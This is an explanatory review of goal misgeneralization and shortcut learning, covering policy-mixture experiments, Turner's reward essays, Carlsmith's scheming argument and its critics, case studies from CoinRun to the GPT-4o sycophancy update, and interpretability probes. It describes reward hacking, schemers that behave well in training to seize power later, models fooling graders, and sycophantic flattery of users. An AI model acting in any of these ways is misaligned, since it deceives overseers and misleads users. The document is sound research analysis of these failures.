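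A pretrained language model starts with many possible ways of responding, and reinforcement learning may simply make some of them more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified version of this. Their model is a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, the probability that the model uses it, and an average training reward rᵢ. Training can change only the weights, through one adjustable number ηᵢ for each policy:

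wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ

Gradient ascent changes each adjustable number ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R), where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. So ηᵢ rises for policies that do better than average and falls for those that do worse.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two things about this process, provided the rewards are not all equal. The weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero, which they call concentration. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight steadily increases its lead, which they call amplification.

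Amplification matters for honesty because other kinds of answer can earn the same reward as honest ones. Suppose a model answers honestly with probability 0.5, says what raters will believe with probability 0.3, and refuses to answer with probability 0.2. Honest and rater-pleasing answers both earn 1 and refusals earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The adjustable number for honesty then rises at a rate of 0.10 and the one for pleasing raters at 0.06, while the one for refusing falls at 0.16. Honesty gains more than pleasing raters only because it started with a higher probability. If those two probabilities were swapped, the same rewards would favour pleasing the raters.

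Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model to behave like such a mixture. They took easy multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each one. A policy named Alice correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while a policy named Bob did the reverse. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 examples split equally between the two policies. Each response began with the name of its policy, so the experimenters could see which one the model was using. After fine-tuning, the model used each policy about half the time.

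Reinforcement learning then trained the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On B questions, which were the same except for the letter in front, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect.

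Accuracy on A did not double, even though the probability of Alice did. The experimenters attribute this to measuring accuracy on the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two policies. In a preliminary run with random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

Accuracy on the untrained set also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets came from different question collections. The same thing happened when the labels were years instead of letters. In that experiment, the model had learned policies that answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 fixed each of those years in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. If developers kept retraining a model like this on recent tasks, it would still fail on the next year's tasks each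 time.

These experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, even when it has the ability to succeed there. They do not show how often this happens, because the experimenters built the setup to produce it. They did not include a policy that answers every question. Alice and Bob each refuse half, and no policy in the other experiments covers all the labels. Training therefore had no demonstrated policy with the intended behaviour to select. Barzdukas and colleagues call the constructions artificial and present them as existence proofs.

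### Does a model come to pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that it is misleading to describe an agent as maximising reward, as reinforcement learning textbooks usually do. That description may make reward seem the most natural thing for a model to learn to aim at. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he thinks most trained agents will not be like this.

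One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot has been processing where the trash is and how to grab it, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out what the button does. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no reason why it would want to seize the button.

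Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the place and reaching red objects. This is his reply to the possible objection that training should favor agents that want reward, because they should get the most of it. He also points out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without producing humans who care mainly about it.

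This is a good argument against assuming that a model will pursue its reward, but it gives developers no reason to assume that the model will pursue what they intended. The intended concept is also just one of the things that accompany reward in training.

Turner also criticises the common division of the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a loss or reward function that would be safe for a model to optimise, and inner alignment means getting the model to optimise it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he imagines developers who want an AI to make diamonds and train it with a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the AI cares about the grader's estimates and not about diamonds. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool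 the grader, so the developers need a grader that a very intelligent system cannot fool. Turner thinks building one may be harder than solving the whole alignment problem.

Turner prefers to think of the loss function as a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. In the same way, a reward does not have to express the final goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it treats for just lifting its front paws. Turner adds that people do not simply maximise the reward signals in their brains. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that those signals helped to form, not trying to get more of them.

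The diamond example is a serious objection to any plan for the model to adopt the grader's score as its goal. It applies directly to Leike and colleagues' hope that developers could learn what the agent is optimising for by understanding the reward function. Turner's alternative also has a gap, because developers would need to know which rewards produce which values, and Turner himself says that predictably controlling how an AI generalises is the hard part.

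The strongest objections to Turner's view of reward concern model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system predicts the results of its actions and picks those with the best predicted reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, optimises for reward in the sense that it searches for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and its reward measures whether it wins. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without this kind of planning. These include methods widely used to train language models.

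Some critics think that this restriction is not enough, because a model-free method can train a network that does its own planning. For example, suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If it is always the left lever during training, a simple network learns to pull left, and it will keep doing so after the reward moves to the right lever. But if the reward occasionally switches levers during training, a network trained with the same algorithm and given a record of its recent rewards can learn to change levers after a few failures, without any further training. Its behaviour follows the reward, even though the algorithm that trained it contains no planning. This suggests that what a model will pursue depends not only on the type of algorithm, but also on the tasks, the information the model receives and its capacity.

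Language models have since become known for reward hacking, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work. Many readers took this as evidence against Turner. He has replied that such a model has found an unintended way to satisfy the grader, which is different from valuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could modify its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He also concedes that he made a mistake, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce a model that reliably chooses the reward signal over finishing its task.

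The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 doesn't settle this dispute, because nobody offered the model reward in exchange for abandoning the task. The dispute matters less than it might seem to a developer who wants an honest model, because a model that tells the truth only when it expects graders to favour the truth has not learned honesty as its aim, whether it wants reward itself or something that reward usually brings.

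### A rival that adapts to the test

A conflict test can expose a model that predicts the engineer's verdict, if someone eventually works out the right answer. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a rival possibility, a "schemer", that could pass such a test. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It also has to care about what happens after the current episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well, and believe that doing well now will help it achieve its later aims.

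The remedy from the two-weight example fails against a schemer. Adding the input (1, −3) worked because the shortcut gave the wrong answer on that input. A schemer gives the right answer on any input it takes to be part of training or a test. It would behave differently only when it believed it could get away with it, and developers cannot easily put that situation into their training data.

One reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. In Carlsmith's version, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers are rewarding. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips or staples over all of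 time, because behaving well in training could help it achieve that goal later. So there seem to be many more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.

Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid it. He does not think that a larger number of schemer-like goals is enough to predict a schemer. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars, because they do not choose arrangements at random. In his invented example, schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million.

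His estimate is about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods and long, varied, real-world tasks to train a coherently goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than human level. He says the number comes from his gut.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why scheming might not arise. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals even if it behaves well, in which case behaving well would not protect them. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which could hurt performance, and developers could increase that disadvantage by giving models less time to think. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward now. Carlsmith thinks these pressures might work against schemers overall, which would matter more than how many possible schemers there are.

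### Regular biases

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. There are far more ways to memorise training examples than to generalise from them, because a network that memorises can do anything on other inputs, while one that generalises has to do something quite specific. Counting would therefore lead us to expect memorisation.

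For example, one network learned to add numbers of up to four digits after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Among all the functions that fit those 992 sums, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network generalised to new sums.

Networks can generalise badly, so the good generalisation that ordinary training produces needs another explanation. Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not end up in them.

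Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all outcomes as equally likely without a reason to favour some. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has a one in six chance of landing on each face, but if every possible orientation were equally likely, it would come to rest on a corner fairly often. The two-weight example supports their conclusion, because infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data but gradient descent from zero reaches the same pair every time.

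Their argument shows that "anything may result" does not follow from "many solutions fit", but it does not show that the regular result will be the intended one. Gradient descent from zero always reached (0.1, 0.3), and those weights always got the conflict input wrong. The addition network was tested on new sums of the same general kind as its training examples, for which the right answers were known. An honest model and one that simulates its evaluator would both do well on a test like that, so developers can't tell from a good result which one they have.

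Belrose and Pope also cite research by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on the training data predicts performance on test data very well, even when the test data look fairly different. This is evidence that networks can handle new inputs. But researchers can't score such a test without knowing the answers, and they don't know them in the case that matters for latent knowledge.

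They make the same criticism of Carlsmith's hazy argument, since one could say just as vaguely that a network has "lots of ways" to memorise. The comparison is weaker here because researchers know from testing networks on new data that they usually avoid memorising. A schemer would try to do well on the equivalent test, so years of good results would be less reassuring. The hazy argument therefore only gives a reason not to dismiss the possibility of scheming, and good evidence about inductive bias should replace it.

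Belrose and Pope think such evidence already points against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody was watching. This tendency has limits, since even a small language model in the Alice and Bob experiment learned to switch from answering to refusing when one letter changed. But the model needed direct demonstrations of that behaviour, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

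Belrose and Pope's more radical objection is that models have no precise inner goals for training to get wrong. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, given that the two nearly always coincide in its surroundings. They think the question need not have an exact answer. In their view, it matters that systems behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and frogs evolved to do this.

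This view is reasonable for the frog. For honesty, however, the two readings lead to different behaviour when code contains a fault that the engineer cannot see, and a capable coding model is likely to encounter such code. This difference matters whether or not the model has precise inner goals. Developers who expect honesty need evidence that their method, applied to their starting model, favours honesty over predicting the evaluator. Evidence that networks generalise well is not specific enough, since changing the units reversed the result in the two-weight example.

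## What have trained systems learned in place of the intended concept?

Researchers have run conflict tests, like the input (1, −3) in the two-weight example, on image classifiers, game-playing agents and robots. Many of these systems relied on a rival concept. In 2025, OpenAI released a chatbot update with a similar fault, which its pre-release checks did not test for.

### Texture instead of shape

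ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled by category, was the standard training set for image classifiers in the 2010s. Many researchers thought that networks trained on it learned to recognise objects by shape, as people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images only from pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

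Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the four networks chose it 17.2% to 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used, chose it 22.1% of the time.

Networks did not need to learn shape to predict many of ImageNet's labels. One that could only combine information within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. To remove the texture shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made the texture uninformative. When the patch network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture 81% of the time in the conflict test. Its top guess was right for 60.2% of ordinary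 photographs, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Another ResNet-50, trained on both sets and then further on the ordinary one, reached 76.7%.

Whether texture was the wrong thing to learn depends on what the designers wanted. Relying on texture had worked well on ImageNet, and the experimenters told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Many researchers had inferred that the networks had learned shape, partly because the networks performed well, and the result is evidence against that inference.

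### Which hospital took the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained networks on chest X-rays, using diagnoses extracted from radiologists' reports as labels. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

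A network trained to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The higher score is misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the mixed set. When tested on one hospital at a time, so that the hospital was the same for every patient, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

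Another network could tell which hospital had taken an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so the images contained that information, but the pneumonia network may not have used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from the two training hospitals and varied how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a cue, although other differences between the hospitals may also have played a part.

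Equalising the rates fixed the problem, but the researchers could do it only because they knew where each X-ray came from. Performance also dropped significantly in only three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from their own hospital. But the Indiana set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

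### Matching words

Early language models had a similar problem with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They were trained on a large set of sentence pairs labeled with the correct verdicts. A sentence often follows from another that contains all its words, so a model could do well just by looking for matching words. Such a model would wrongly conclude from "the lawyer was advised by the banker" that "the lawyer advised the banker".

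In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies another were relying on three simple rules. A network using the broadest rule accepts the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. The two narrower rules require the second sentence to be an unbroken stretch of the first, or a complete grammatical part of it. A network using any of these rules would wrongly infer from "if the train has left, the guests are stranded" that the train has left. The researchers wrote a test set with many sentences on which the rules fail, and the networks they tested did very poorly on it, including BERT, then one of the best language models. They concluded that the networks had probably adopted the rules. This is a reasonable inference, though a network might also do badly on unusual sentences for other reasons.

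Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that larger models still learn shortcuts. They cite research on large language models, which are far larger than BERT and newer than the image networks above. In their own experiment, a network had to sort coloured pictures of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. It learned to use the colour early in training and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made it rely more on colour, while computing each update from fewer examples made it rely less on colour. What a network learns from the same task can therefore depend on how, and for how long, developers train it.

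### A test that keeps the right answer fixed

A drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs can mean that the task has become harder. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a setting where they could rule this out. Their models predict which of two search programs will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape, and are trained on how the programs performed on other landscapes. Both programs use only the order of the heights they find. Stretching the height scale unevenly, while keeping higher points higher, therefore does not change the steps either program takes or the correct prediction.

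Accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. One model scored 0.85 on ordinary test landscapes but only 0.23 on stretched versions of them, so it must have been using information that made no difference to the programs.

Tanaka and colleagues tried two fixes. When they gave the model only the ranks of the heights, it scored 0.66 on both the ordinary and the stretched landscapes. Adding stretched landscapes to the training data raised scores on stretched test landscapes from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53 for programs that search by rank. But it lowered some scores on ordinary landscapes by up to 0.31. Models that received only ranks came last in the ordinary test, so a developer who relied on that test would have rejected the version that held up best on stretched landscapes.

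### The tank detector

The most famous example of a network learning the wrong thing probably never happened. In the usual story, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network works perfectly on the original photographs but does no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then realise that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from the photographs without tanks, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

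*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story and finds no original source. The versions differ on whether it happened in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and on whether the tanks appeared in sun or under cloud. In one version, the network learned to use the angle of the shadows, and in another, a difference in how the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, rules out one promising set of military images as the source because a 1992 article had already told the story and called it a "legend".

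The most likely origin of the tank story is a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier and suggesting to the speaker that it was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have described work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague. Their research group was already planning to remove differences in overall brightness from its images. The army classified the final reports, which may help explain why nobody corrected the story.

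Research papers still repeat the story. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, present it as a real case in their introduction, although one of the web pages they cite for it describes it as possibly apocryphal. Another popular example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people could spot the fault. A 2017 article described the fault as an accident.

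*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that this sort of failure is less common than the story suggests. Developers now vary the brightness of training images and usually start from a network already trained on a large, varied set of photographs. If biased data often made systems useless, the essay argues, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need an invented one. It cites a study in which an older type of classifier recognised cars with 57% accuracy on pictures from its own dataset and 36% on pictures from another, a large drop but not a collapse. This is a fair correction, but starting from a network trained on ImageNet doesn't always prevent the problem. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks started that way and still appear to have used the hospital as a cue.

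### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and the intended goal was to get it. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to play them well.

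Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Because the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. To test this, they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

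One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated how much reward to expect. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different things from the same rewards, and neither had learned to value the coin.

Failures are hard to count because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In some levels it reached the end and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the agent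 had mostly learned the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomness helped further. One reader of an early version of their chart estimated that the first 2% cut failures to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level, but anywhere within it, learned to get them wherever they were.

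The same kind of fix worked less well in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse learned to go there. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around the corner, but the mouse kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys and trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use, even though collecting keys had not perfectly matched the reward in training.

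In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it was tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as a failure only if the designers meant "line".

Armstrong and colleagues tested a fix that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their program, ACE, used 50 levels with randomly placed coins to produce two candidate goals, roughly "go right" and "get the coin". A person picked the correct one, and the agent trained on it. Its success rate rose to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, reached 65.42%. These are real gains, but the company that owns ACE ran the test, and its paper covers only this game.

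Small agents still fail this way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on two cheese games and on the keys and chests. In the cheese games, every method produced agents that did well when the intended and rival goals required the same actions, so their scores on those levels did not show which goal they had learned. When the goals conflicted, agents that failed at the intended goal often still pursued the rival competently.

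### Robots that follow the background

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text and train it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. They want the robot to follow the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of these models on demonstrations in which something visible, as well as the instruction, indicated the task, and then tested them.

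In one simulation, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or its right. The background was always brown when the instruction was "left" and white when it was "right". In another, each of two tasks had its own camera angle. The experimenters then swapped the pairs, for example by giving the "left" instruction with a white background. They counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the visual cue and called this the shortcut rate.

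With the swapped camera angles, a model called π0 had a shortcut rate of 99% and never completed the task in the instruction. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, had a shortcut rate of zero, but it did not follow instructions reliably either. It completed the right task in only 10% of the swapped trials, compared with 62% with the original pairs. A test that counted only shortcuts would have greatly overstated how well SmolVLA followed instructions.

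The cube task shows how much a model's earlier training can matter. SmolVLA, which had already learned from other robot demonstrations, again had a shortcut rate of zero. Gerigk and colleagues removed that earlier experience from another copy by resetting the part that produces actions. After training on the same cube demonstrations, this copy had a shortcut rate of 100%. In the two-weight example, a head start on the intended feature changed the outcome in a similar way. Neither the size of the underlying picture-and-text network nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted which models would use the shortcut.

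A stronger cue could still mislead SmolVLA. Its shortcut rate on a physical robot was zero when the colour of a cup indicated the task, but rose to 27.5% when a blue towel in the background also indicated the task.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a fix called task scrubbing. They add a classifier that predicts the task from the visual information, and train the model to process that information in a way that makes the classifier fail. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. With the swapped camera angles, task scrubbing cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised its success rate from zero to 48%, with almost no loss on the original pairs. It was less reliable for a newer model, π0.5. One of three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on the original pairs fell from 66% to 45%. On the physical robot with the towel, both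 models they tested succeeded in more than 90% of swapped trials after scrubbing, though each result comes from a single training run and 40 trials.

The strength of the scrubbing has to suit each model, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly from results on swapped trials. Developers who didn't know about the misleading cue could not choose it that way. How to choose the strength from ordinary results alone is still an open problem.

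### An update that told users what they liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

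OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals meant to reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

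Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it decided to go ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had rewarded. A conflict test would have needed questions where a good answer was one the user did not want to hear.

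OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback removed the sycophantic update but did not show that the company could use the new reward without making the model sycophantic again. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to delay a release.

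This account is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, since OpenAI itself said so and withdrew the update. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how often the model flattered people before and after, or what happened when it removed only that reward. Raters' habits can also affect a reward in less obvious ways, as the bias against hedging words did in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

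### What the failures have in common

The table lists cases in which researchers measured both a failure and the effect of a fix.

| System and training signal | Intended concept | Learned instead | Test and result | Fix and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, category labels | Shape | Mostly texture | Shape and texture conflict: 22% of choices follow shape | Repainted training pictures: 81% follow shape |
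| X-ray network, diagnoses from reports | Signs of pneumonia | Partly the hospital | New hospital: AUC of 0.815, against 0.931 at the training hospitals | Equal pneumonia rates: no significant drop |
| Predictor for search programs, past results | Features that affect the programs | Partly the height scale | Stretched heights: R² falls from 0.85 to 0.23 | Ranks only: 0.66 on both |
| CoinRun agent, reward for the coin | Get the coin | Move right | Random positions: gets 59% of coins, against 56% for a crude program | ACE with one human choice: 72% |
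| π0 robot model, demonstrations | Follow the instruction | Follow the camera angle | Swapped angles: 99% shortcuts, no successes | Task scrubbing: no shortcuts, 48% successes |

All of these systems did well enough on ordinary examples for their designers to think they had learned the intended concept. But they learned unintended concepts for different reasons. In CoinRun, every reward was correct, but going right earned as much as getting the coin. More varied levels helped, though more accurate rewards would not have. The pneumonia network did better on X-rays from a mix of hospitals if it used the source hospital as a clue, so training favoured that shortcut. In ChatGPT, the ratings could favour flattery, and more varied conversations would not solve that if users kept rewarding it.

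Most of the successful fixes broke the link between the rival concept and the right answer, either by changing the training data or by removing information from the input. Researchers first had to identify the rival concept. ACE required less human input because it produced the two possible goals itself, but a person still had to recognise the right one.

The camera-angle and cube experiments are also direct evidence that training data alone do not determine what a model learns. Different models trained on identical demonstrations had shortcut rates ranging from zero to 100%. A developer who has tested one model therefore can't assume that another will learn the same thing from the same data.

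### How often does it happen?

These cases prove that a network can fail to learn the intended concept from its training signal, but they don't establish how often this happens. Ten published failures might come from twenty training runs or from a million, and researchers have little reason to publish a paper about a network that learned what everyone expected.

Researchers also set up many of these failures deliberately. The original maze game puts the cheese in random places, and Langosco and colleagues moved it to a fixed corner to see whether the mouse would learn the location. Gerigk and colleagues paired each robot task with a visual cue for the same reason. This is a sensible way to study how failures arise, but it makes them much more common in the experiments than they need be elsewhere. Selected videos can also make failures look more common than they are. The website for *Goal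 Misgeneralization* labels its CoinRun videos "cherry-picked", but people who see the clips elsewhere may not see the label.

Papers also reuse the same few examples. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) calls the two versions of CoinRun the "flagship" environments for demonstrating the problem. Several papers about one game show that the result is repeatable, but not that it is widespread. A reader who counts papers to judge how common the problem is will count CoinRun many times, and may also count the tank detector.

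The selection can also hide failures. People can test only for cues they suspect, so a system may rely for years on one that nobody has thought of. OpenAI discovered the extent of the sycophancy only after release, when it saw how the model behaved with real users. A company that finds a similar fault before release may never report it publicly.

Studies that report successes alongside failures, such as the five hospital comparisons by Zech and colleagues, are the most useful for estimating how often systems learn something other than the intended concept. Even these cover only a few systems, which the researchers chose because they expected trouble. A reliable estimate would require listing training runs before anyone knew the results and applying the same conflict tests to each.

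## What has been found inside networks when the intended concept was looked for?

A conflict test can catch only rival concepts that someone has thought of. Researchers can also test a representation claim by examining the network's internal activity. For the claim to be true, the network must both contain the intended concept and use it.

### The tools

To build a probe, researchers run a network on labelled examples, record its activity and train a small classifier to predict the labels from it. If the classifier also works on new examples, the activity carries information about the label. The simplest probes are linear and take a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. A concept that a linear probe can read corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers.

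Unlike probes, which find only concepts that someone has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the studied network's activity from a large set of components, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it after what those inputs seem to have in common. The name is a guess, and other inputs may show that it is wrong.

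Circuit tracing follows how one feature influences another from input to output, and produces a diagram of the steps in between. The diagram often describes a simplified copy of the network, so researchers have to check it against the original using causal interventions. They delete part of the original network's activity, strengthen it, or replace it with activity from a different input, then compare the change in the output with their prediction.

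Interventions are necessary because a network may not use the information it contains, as with the models that learned to bluff on logic puzzles. *RigidBench* (2026) found that linear probes could read the positions of moving objects from activity throughout Wan, a model that generates video. It then tested whether Wan used this information by removing the part of the activity that encoded position and running the rest of the network without it.

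*When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) gives a small example of unused information. The example has four possible states and three tasks, each with its own right answers. One representation distinguishes all four states, so it contains everything any of the tasks requires. But a decision rule that was best for one task was not the best for either of the others. A probe could have read the right answer to a new task from the representation while the system was still answering the old one.

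### Concepts that carry other information

Developers can try to build a concept into a network by reserving part of the network for it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first turn an input into scores for concepts that people have named, then compute the answer from those scores alone. One such model grades arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they appear to show a doctor why a knee received its grade.

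Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the scores mean what their names suggest. They allowed the X-ray model only one of its ten concepts at a time. If the score for bone spurs contained only information about bone spurs, the model should have done no better than a predictor given the true answer about bone spurs. It did much better, because the scores also carried other information about the knee. When both halves of the model were trained together, its typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while the predictor's was between 0.59 and 0.80.

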